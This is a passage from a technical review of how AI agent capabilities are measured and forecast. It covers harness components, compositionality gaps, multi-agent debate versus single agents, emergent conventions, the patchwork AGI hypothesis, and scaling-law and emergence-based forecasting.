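Reasoning and reflection seem to work well together. In the single run, adding either one to tools alone lowered the score. Adding the two losses gives a forecast of 0.145 for all three components together, but they scored 0.271, which is 0.126 higher. In the ten-run averages, the forecast is 0.175 and the score is 0.220, a smaller difference of 0.045. Liu presents this effect as exploratory.

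The wording of the instructions matters too. Liu wrote three versions with the same meaning, and tools alone beat the full set in all three. But the ranking of the six combinations tested varied between versions, with rank correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49 (1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders). A developer's measurement of the effect of "planning" would therefore depend partly on how the planning instructions were worded.

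Small models and low scores limit how far these results apply. Without tools, every score was below 0.1, so a harmful component could hardly lower it. Four steps also leave little time for a plan or a record of findings to help. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, tools alone scored 0.396 and the full set 0.398, so there was no sign of interference. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best combination scored 0.441 and the full set 0.372, but Liu ran this only once and the difference could be due to chance.

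It is also unclear why the extra instructions hurt the small model. Liu tried to rule out prompt length by replacing components with meaningless text of the same length. These versions scored about 0.03, about the same as the bare system, which suggests the text replaced the tools as well. A better control would keep the tools and replace only the other components.

The results also don't show that agents can do without memory, because Liu tested an instruction to remember rather than a store of notes. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues on an automatically improved coding harness. The gains came from tools, long-term memory and middleware (the code that runs between the model and its tools), while the system prompt alone did not help.

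### Combining abilities inside a model

Even a single model can complete each step of a task correctly when tested separately but fail the whole task. For example, it may correctly answer who wrote a book and when that person was born, yet give the wrong answer when asked for the birth year of the book's author. In 2022 Press and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 models, using two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and called it the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples in which a model correctly produces f(x) from x, and g(f(x)) from f(x), but not g(f(x)) directly from x.

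These failures add to the errors a model makes on the individual steps. If a model gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second step right 90% of the time, and the two are independent, it gets both right on 81% of two-step questions and should answer those correctly. The gap counts only failures within that 81%. If the gap is 10% of all questions, the model answers about 71% correctly, ignoring lucky answers.

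The 2025 paper found the gap again in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and on a wider range of tasks, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested two-step questions across languages and found failure rates of up to 18% even though the model had answered both sub-questions correctly. It also found that models sometimes answer the whole question correctly without answering the sub-questions correctly. Passing tests of the parts therefore doesn't guarantee success on the whole, and isn't always necessary for it.

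A harness can avoid the gap by asking for the author in one call and putting the name into a second call that asks for the birth year. Each call is then the same task the tester measured separately, so the results for the parts should predict the result for the whole. Someone still has to divide the question correctly, and the first answer has to contain everything the second call needs. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle met these conditions.

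### Predicting success from what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe ADeLe, a method that breaks tasks down by the abilities they require. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and how unusual the question is, each scored from 0 to 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities form a profile.

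In one example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It should fail because its second ability is too low, and its high third ability doesn't make up for that. Such abilities are called non-compensatory, and they can't simply be added up to predict performance. Other abilities are compensatory. For example, a system may recognise a person by voice when the picture is blurred.

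Under the additive hypothesis, a large enough gain from one component can always make up for a weakness in another. This is often wrong for agents. For example, an agent that can't find the file with the bug gains nothing from a better editing tool.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 15 models to predict whether the model would answer a given question correctly. They trained each classifier on the demands of each question and whether the model had answered it correctly. They measured the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier predicts a higher chance of success on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5. The average in the table gives more weight to the more accurate models.

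| Questions to predict | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The predictions are useful well beyond the training questions, though they get worse as questions become less familiar. A classifier based on the question's words did almost as well on familiar tasks but scored 0.48 on new benchmarks, no better than guessing. The demand ratings evidently capture something more general than vocabulary.

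Models that write out long reasoning, such as o1, became harder to predict on new benchmarks than most other models. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is a shortage of very difficult questions. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so the classifier had few failures to learn from. Newer models would probably make this problem worse.

After the work appeared in *Nature*, Microsoft's post about it, *ADeLe*, claimed roughly 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure looks like the AUROC of 0.88 in the 2025 version, which would not mean that 88% of the predictions were right. It also matches the result for familiar tasks, not new ones.

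ADeLe predicts a model's performance on a new question from its results on thousands of others, so it works only for models that exist. Few of those questions involved acting as an agent. A harness also changes what a task requires of the model. With a search tool, for example, the model needs less stored knowledge but must be able to write good queries. To apply ADeLe to a system, someone would have to rate the work the harness leaves to the model.

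### Scores and rankings under a new harness

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tried to predict an agent's score on a whole benchmark from its results on some of the tasks. The data covered eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga used some of the agents to choose the tasks and fit a formula, then predicted the full scores of the others. The parts in this study are tasks rather than system components, but Ndzomga also tested whether the predictions held for unfamiliar harnesses.

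| Left out when fitting | R² for scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| All agents with one harness | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.54 | 0.90 |

These figures use the method of choosing tasks that worked best on each benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic. Averaged over all the methods, R² fell from 0.74 to 0.50 when a harness was left out, and the rank correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.87. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, R² was below zero, so the predictions were worse than giving every agent the average score, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

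Predicted rankings are more reliable than predicted scores because many errors leave the order unchanged. If a new harness raises every agent's score by ten points, or halves the gaps between them, the predicted scores will be wrong but the ranking will still be right. When a harness was left out, Ndzomga still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly.

The new harness may not be the main reason R² fell, however. R² fell even further when Ndzomga left out a random fifth of the agents, although the agents used for fitting usually included others with the same harnesses. In both cases, fitting on fewer agents or predicting a small group could explain some of the drop.

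Ndzomga ranked agents, each a model combined with its harness, so the study doesn't show whether the best model in one harness is also the best in another. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the harness often reorders the models. The two studies therefore don't conflict, even though seven of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks came from the leaderboard that Gundlach and colleagues analysed.

Starace's results on the harder GAIA questions provide a small, direct test of whether models keep their ranking when the harness changes. The scores changed a lot, but only the top two models, Gemini and GPT-5.5, swapped places, so nine of the ten pairs of models kept their order. The models were far apart in ability, which makes a stable ranking more likely.

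The results most likely to carry over to a new system are therefore a clear lead of one model over another and a very large effect, such as that of Liu's tools. The effects of smaller components, and the best set of components, need new tests when the task or the model changes. The score itself carries over worst, unless the harness runs the same steps that the tester measured. A rough ranking may be enough to choose a model, but it doesn't show whether any system reaches the success rate of at least τ that a capability claim requires.

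## Do groups of agents have capabilities that no single agent has?

Suppose one agent fails to repair a login fault, but a group of three succeeds. The agents may have helped one another, or the group may simply have done three times as much work. To tell which, a tester has to compare the group with a single agent given the same total computation, information and tools.

### Giving one agent the same resources

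In a typical debate, each of K agents answers a question, reads the others' answers and answers again, for T rounds. This takes K × T calls, and from the second round the prompts also contain the other agents' messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate attempts by one agent would use the same number of tokens:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If r = 0.2, five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 23 attempts by one agent. A fair test would compare the debate with a vote over 23 attempts, but studies often compare it with a single attempt.

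A tester comparing a group with a single agent can rarely match every resource they use. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or verifiers. The tester states in advance which of these to match, and the conclusion then depends on which side used more. The tester can conclude that the group is better only if a single agent used at least as much and still did worse. A single agent that used no more and did at least as well is enough to rule out an advantage for the group.

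Choi and colleagues tested 14 model-benchmark pairs. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five attempts 74.7%. Those five attempts were the first round of the debate, so voting on them without further debate would have taken less compute and been more accurate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single attempt and the study also reported a result for repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the group did no better than repeated sampling. Most of those 53 groups had beaten the single attempt by a margin small enough to be noise. The other 70 comparisons don't prove that communication helped, because the repeated samples may have used fewer tokens than the group. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so we can't use these numbers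 to estimate how often group gains are real in general.

Debate can even make answers worse. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, the expected change in that share is

(1 − p)a − pb

Debate raises a group's accuracy only if its starting accuracy, p, is below a/(a + b), where a is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and b is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, debate helps a group that starts below 75% accuracy and harms one that starts above it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of a small Llama model debated multiple-choice exam questions. They agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. Overall, debate was about as accurate as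 voting with the same number of tokens.

### Can messages add information?

If every agent receives the same prompt, their messages can't contain anything about the answer that wasn't already in the prompt or the model's weights. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use this point and a theorem called the data processing inequality to argue that one agent should do at least as well as a group. An agent with the full context could write the messages itself and then read them, so an agent with only the messages can't do better.

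The theorem assumes that an agent makes perfect use of its context, but real models often overlook things in a long context. Tran and Kiela therefore expect groups to catch up with a single agent when that agent uses its context poorly, for instance because the context is full of distractions. The theorem also covers only information, and a model may need more computation to use information it already has. The theorem doesn't show whether debate or sampling is the better use of that computation.

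Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several facts, giving a single agent and five types of group the same allowance of reasoning tokens. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every allowance except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. The comparison is less reliable for the two Gemini models because they showed much less reasoning in a single call than the allowance permitted, while groups, which made several calls, showed more.

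The case for group capabilities is stronger when the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task in which five agents choose among four candidates. All five agents see four criteria that favour a wrong candidate. Six other criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them.

| System | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Vote of five agents with partial evidence | 7.7% |
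| Vote over 30 attempts with partial evidence | 1.0% |
| Debate among five agents with partial evidence | 18.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

The debate used about as many tokens as the 30 attempts and did much better, so the group beat single agents that had the same partial evidence. But it still did worse than guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. When the program replaced their messages with messages about other questions, the score rose to 24.8%, so it is hard to attribute the gain over voting to the content of the debate.

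This model does far better alone than in a group if someone can put all the evidence in one prompt. That isn't always possible, for example when two companies won't share their records with each other. Their agents might together solve a problem that neither could solve alone, although this model was poor at doing so.

### Five ways to organise agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five architectures, or ways of dividing work and routing messages among agents. The first is a single agent. In an independent group, three agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A centralized group has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to three others and checks the results. In a decentralized group, three agents debate. A hybrid group has an orchestrator, but the other agents also send messages to each other.

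The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of architecture, model and benchmark, using nine models and six benchmarks. The table gives average scores for three of the architectures.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent group | Centralized group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
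| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The largest relative gain Kim and colleagues report is 80.8%, for the centralized group on Finance Agent, and the largest relative loss is 70.0%, for the independent group on PlanCraft. The average change across all groups and benchmarks was close to zero. Decentralized groups did slightly better than a single agent on Workbench and BrowseComp-Plus.

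The paper attributes the difference to how well each task divides into parts. For a question about a merger, one agent can read regulatory news, another can read company filings and a third can assess the effect on operations. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The centralized group had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so most of the coordination was wasted.

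However, the finance result doesn't meet the equal-resources standard. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but a single agent took an average of 7 turns per task, while the groups took between 11 and 44. Their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens also imply that the centralized groups used about three times as many tokens as the single agent. The independent group, whose members never communicated, scored 55% on Finance Agent, so about 20 of the 28 points that the centralized group gained were available without messages between agents.

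The losses are more convincing. On PlanCraft, every type of group did much worse than a single agent despite taking more turns, so an overall lack of resources can't explain the result. This doesn't show that no group could do well there, because Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for every architecture.

### Predicting which architecture will work

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a system's score from the model's general ability, the task and measurements of how the agents coordinate. Its R² was 0.37 on combinations left out of the fitting. A simpler formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.36, so the extra terms hardly improved the predictions.

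The full formula was better at choosing an architecture. It identified the best one for 87% of the left-out combinations, compared with 54% for a formula that used only the model's ability and 20% for random choice. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the formula wrongly chose the hybrid group each time. It predicted that the hybrid groups would score 56%, but they scored between 39% and 44%. Another type of group did best with all three models, beating the single agent by 3 points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 points for each of the two Gemini models.

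The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb: adding agents helps when a single agent scores below about 45%, and hurts when it scores above that. In the fitted formula, the benefit of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z

where z is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The benefit reaches zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The first number is so uncertain that it could be negative, which makes the exact threshold doubtful.

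The evidence for a threshold also has problems. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, and once Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the second number was no longer statistically significant. They say the effect survived this check, but the term that remained significant shows only that systems score higher on tasks where single agents score higher.

The rule predicted the direction of the change in 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each case had only 20 tasks, and Kim and colleagues compared the single agent with the best of four groups. Samples this small can also produce the pattern by chance, because a single agent that gets lucky on its 20 tasks appears both more capable and harder for a group to improve on.

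### A test with customers

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in customer service, which Kim and colleagues had not covered. Another model played the customer in roughly 7,950 conversations about airline bookings, retail orders and phone problems. The group had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an agent that advised on company policy. Yang and Shi limited how many tokens the group could write, based on how many the single agent used.

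The group scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and subject that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the group scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the group at best matched the single agent in those two cases, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

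This is good evidence against that group, but the design had a serious fault. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent did not carry out about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but did not rerun the main experiment with it. The data also didn't show whether groups help less as models get stronger. In the one tied case, using a different model as the customer gave the group a 10-point advantage.

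Random variation makes small gains hard to trust. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared three coordination settings in two batches of runs. The differences between settings ranged from −3 to 18 points. The largest did not recur in the other batch, and none was statistically significant. By the paper's estimate, noise alone could produce gaps of up to about 15 points.

### Does it matter if the gain is only computation?

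Many reported group gains probably come from extra computation, since almost all the comparisons above that held resources roughly equal favour the single agent or show no clear difference. But a group may still have a capability that comes from extra computation. Someone who uses fifty agents to find a fault has still found it, whether or not a single agent could have done so with fifty times the tokens.

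Sometimes a single agent can't use the same amount of computation as a group. One agent doing the work of fifty may take up to fifty times as long, so a group may meet a one-hour deadline that no single agent could. The single agent's context may also fill up, although a harness that stores its work elsewhere can help.

How to predict a group's gain depends on where the gain comes from. If a group does well only because it makes many attempts, a tester can estimate its success from one agent's success rate and the verifier's quality, without building the group. If the gain comes from what the agents tell each other, tests of one agent won't show it unless they also cover how that agent responds to messages.

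### How a group forms a convention

Some properties of groups have no equivalent in a single agent's score. An agent can prefer a name for something, but it takes a group to agree on one. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which later appeared in *Science Advances*, Ashery and colleagues studied this with the naming game:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a population.
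2. Each chooses a name from the same list, such as X or Y, without seeing the other's choice.
3. The agents gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't.
4. The program adds both choices and the points to each agent's history, which becomes part of its next prompt.
5. The program picks another pair and repeats the process.

No agent saw the choices made in other pairs, and nobody told the agents which name to use, but the populations still settled on a shared name. They also showed collective bias, meaning that the same name kept winning when Ashery and colleagues repeated the game. The population chose X over Y in all 40 runs, but it chose F over J in 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

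Ashery and colleagues found that collective bias could appear even when the agents had no preference individually. A simplified version of the game helps to explain this. Suppose 24 agents start evenly divided between X and Y, and whenever two agents disagree, one of them adopts the other's name. If X wins each disagreement with probability p, the whole population ends up using X with probability

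p¹² / (p¹² + (1 − p)¹²)

This is the voting formula from the Towers of Hanoi experiment, with a required lead of 12. At p = 0.5, each name wins half the time. X wins 92% of the time at p = 0.55 and 99% at p = 0.6.

Asking an agent for its first choice doesn't reveal p, because p describes how agents react to a disagreement. An agent with no history may pick X and Y equally often, yet be slightly more willing to switch from Y to X than from X to Y. A tester could detect this difference by showing one agent many invented histories, but would need several hundred to distinguish a probability of 0.55 from 0.5. The tester would then have to work out or simulate how such a small preference affects a population.

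Tests of individual agents sometimes predict what a group will do. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A before playing, and the populations settled on A.

*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) supports testing agents with invented situations. It combined the agents' responses with data on the structure of their society (who meets whom again, what information they see and how much time they have) to predict whether a social mechanism would still work in a larger population. Changing one part of this structure reversed the effect of population size, even though the agents and their behavioural rule stayed the same. The agents' responses also changed between versions of a model, so testers would have to measure them again for each version.

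*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that large, interconnected populations produce patterns that are irreducible to their individual members. This is true if "individual members" means each agent's behaviour in isolation. But a tester who also knows how the agents respond to each other and who meets whom may be able to predict the pattern by simulation, as with Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods. The naming game seems to be a case of weak emergence.

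Collective bias is also a propensity rather than a capability, since it is the group's tendency to choose one name over another. A developer could measure every capability of the group correctly and still miss it.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a much larger claim about groups. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Safety researchers mostly assume that it will arrive as a single system. The paper's "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general capability may first come from coordination among agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills and access to different tools. This would require four things to be true.

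For a group to have capabilities that no single agent has, its agents would have to differ in useful ways. Useful differences in skill are doubtful, because many agents run on the same few models, and even different models tend to make the same mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixing two small models made their errors overlap less but improved voting by only 0.3 points. Differences in access are easier to find. One agent may be able to read a hospital's records while another can order its supplies, even if both use the same model.

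They would also have to coordinate well enough to use those differences. The experiments above are discouraging, because agents failed to share relevant facts, duplicated work and carried out instructions incorrectly. Some evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that communicating agents had reached milestones that similar agents would probably not have reached alone.

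The third premise, that the combined capability would be general, is the hardest to assess. A group with a thousand specialists may handle a thousand kinds of task and still fail on a new one, because the group has to work out which specialists the new task needs. If one agent can do that for any task, much of the generality seems to lie in that agent rather than the group. Markets divide up work without anyone planning the whole, and companies make products no employee fully understands, which a supporter could cite as evidence for the premise. But both consist of people, who are already generally intelligent, so they don't show that a group of narrow agents could do the same.

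Finally, the group would have to reach the capability before any single system does. If the 45% rule holds, groups lose their advantage as individual agents improve. But a group can always include the best available agent, so it need not do worse than that agent if it can identify when to leave the work to it. Chen's results suggest that the group may not do much better either.

Tomašev and colleagues propose testing and governing groups as well as individual agents, for example by having agents trade in closed or partly closed "sandbox economies" with market rules, audits and records of each agent's reputation. There is a case for testing groups even if some of the four premises are false, because collective bias can arise in a population too simple to be generally intelligent, and a test of each agent's first choice would miss it.

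## Can a capability be predicted before the model is trained?

Before training a new model for the agent that repairs login faults, a developer might want to know whether it will repair more faults than the current model, whether it will repair at least 90% of them, and whether it will do something nobody has thought to test. Forecasters are fairly good at predicting that a score will rise and worse at predicting when it will reach a given level. They have almost no way to predict abilities that nobody has thought to test.

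### From training loss to a test score

During training, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction has a loss close to zero. The average loss over a large body of text falls very regularly as developers use more computing power. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common formula for this:

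L(C) = c / Cᵞ + h

Here C is the computing power used in training, and h is the loss that would remain however large C became. A developer trains several small models, fits c, γ and h to their losses, and uses the fitted equation to predict the loss of a larger model trained in the same way. Wei and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

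Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show how to get from the loss to a score in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If the loss on a token is L, the model gives the right token a probability of e⁻ᴸ. If an answer earns a point only when all n of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, the chance of earning the point is (e⁻ᴸ)ⁿ, or e⁻ⁿᴸ. This is the same formula as for a chain of steps.

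The table shows a hypothetical family of models whose loss halves with each tenfold increase in size. Each answer is ten tokens long.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance one token is right | Chance all ten are right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

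An evaluator who counts wrong tokens sees steady progress from the start, but one who credits only perfect answers, and has only 100 test questions, will probably record no successes for the smallest model, a couple for the next, and then a steep climb.

Small errors in the predicted loss can become large errors in the predicted score. If the loss turns out 0.02 higher than predicted, the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is 18% lower than the forecast. For an answer of 100 tokens, it is 86% lower.

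The predicted loss is also an average over all kinds of text, of which login repairs are a tiny part. A developer can therefore predict the average precisely without knowing the loss on the tokens that matter for the task.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities, such as three-digit addition, that appeared suddenly as models got larger. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of these jumps resulted from how the tests were scored.

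Schaeffer and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers earned a point, the ability to get four- or five-digit answers right seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by how many digits were wrong, performance improved gradually. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance.

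Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which earlier researchers had identified many abilities that appeared suddenly. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the reference answer exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

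Other researchers found jumps that this doesn't explain. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), measured performance on two exam-style benchmarks using the Brier score and the probability of the right answer. Performance still began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which progress stays abrupt, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

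The survey also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. This criticism weakens one part of their BIG-Bench analysis, but not the finding about the two scoring rules, which is based on jumps that people marked by hand.

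Training runs at the same scale can also differ sharply. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small networks on addition with different random starting points and tested them on longer numbers. The results formed separate clusters, even under a continuous measure based on the model's worst token. A smooth average over many runs could therefore hide that each run either learns the ability or doesn't.

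A different reply is to accept the argument about scoring but question how much it matters. Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. For many tasks, only complete success counts. An agent's fix to a login page is no use if the page still accepts empty passwords, even if most of the fix is correct.

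In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The evidence suggests that scoring explains many, but not all, of the original jumps. For forecasting, it matters more whether anything measurable changes before the score does. Even a steep rise can be predictable. In the invented example, anyone who knows the loss curve can calculate the chance of a perfect answer at every model size.

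To do the same for a real task, a forecaster needs a smooth measure that suits the task. An addition problem has one correct string of digits, so the probability of that string works well. But many different edits can repair a login fault, so the probability of any one edit is a poor predictor of how often the agent will succeed.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

When small models already have some success at a task, extending the trend in their scores can predict the performance of much larger models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) cites an OpenAI forecast for a model trained with a thousand times more computing power than the models the forecast was based on. But if every small model scores at chance, the trend is flat and can't be used to predict when scores will start to rise.

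Such forecasts also apply only to models trained in the same way. Ruan and colleagues point out that researchers often have just three to five models from one family, which makes it hard to tell a sudden jump from a smooth but steep curve, so they combined results from 77 public models across 21 families.

They first collect each model's scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then use principal component analysis to find the few weighted combinations of these scores that best reproduce the full set. One combination, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%. Finally, they fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on the target task from these three combinations.

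To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions closely matched the rise in scores, even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. Predictions based on training compute alone had much larger errors, probably because some model families get more ability than others from the same amount of compute.

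The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 models released since then. One was Llama-3.1-405B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, the model that set the usual upper limit for the fit. They report that the forecasts held up for this model.

The results for agents are more relevant to systems, but they come from very few test models. Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve to weaker models and used it to accurately predict GPT-4's overall score on two agent benchmarks. They tested only GPT-4 on one benchmark, and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the other. Programming scores contributed most to the predictions.

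This forecast used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so the model had already been trained and only its performance as an agent was unknown. To make the forecast before training, a developer would first have to predict those simpler scores from the planned computing power. This is possible because Ruan and colleagues found that general ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute within most model families (R² above 0.9), but it adds another source of error. This extra step also doesn't work for a family with a new training method and no earlier members.

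The same approach predicted how much models would improve on mathematics problems if they wrote out their reasoning, and how much more they would improve with a vote over five such attempts. Written reasoning helped stronger models much more than weaker ones, while the extra gain from voting varied less with model strength. A developer can therefore sometimes predict the benefit of a simple addition to a model, as well as the model's own score.

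### Fine-tuning a model to see further ahead

Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every available model scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning on examples of a task allows weaker models to start scoring above chance, and that adding more examples extends this to even weaker models. They used this pattern to estimate when a model would start to succeed without fine-tuning.

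They describe the score as flat until the training loss L falls below some value E, and then as rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, and A is how fast the score rises. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E, which they model as

E(D) = k × (log D)ᵃ + C

where k, a and C are numbers to fit. Snell and colleagues took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, fine-tuned them on varying numbers of examples and fitted both formulas together. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The resulting value of E is the predicted turning point for a model without fine-tuning.

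They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of the true one (a nat is the unit of loss when loss is calculated with the natural logarithm). They then removed the most advanced copies of the small model to see how early a prediction could succeed.

| Benchmark | How far ahead, in training compute |
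|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar judgements) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These are the earliest successful predictions, and one later prediction on GSM8K narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that the range is far smaller than OpenAI's factor of a thousand, and that the most serious risks may require forecasting further ahead.

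They also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that the Llama 2 models almost never solved. It predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. The predicted turning point was only 0.15 nats beyond that model, so at this scale an error of 0.1 nats, which would count as a success, could put the predicted size off by a factor of two or three.

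The method predicts when the score will rise above chance, but not when it will reach 50% or 90%. It also requires a training set for the task. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. They don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that more training would have caused, so no theory shows where the method will fail.

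### Predicting a single training run

Some forecasts come after training has begun. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) claims to predict when induction will appear in a particular training run, with reliable margins of error. Induction is the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Maria Lopez" has appeared once and "Maria" appears again, a model capable of induction predicts "Lopez".

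Earlier research had shown that a component linking each token to the one before it forms in the network before induction appears. Howe measured this component throughout training and raised an alarm when its strength passed a fixed level. In 30 runs that differed only in their random starting point, induction appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training time up to that point.

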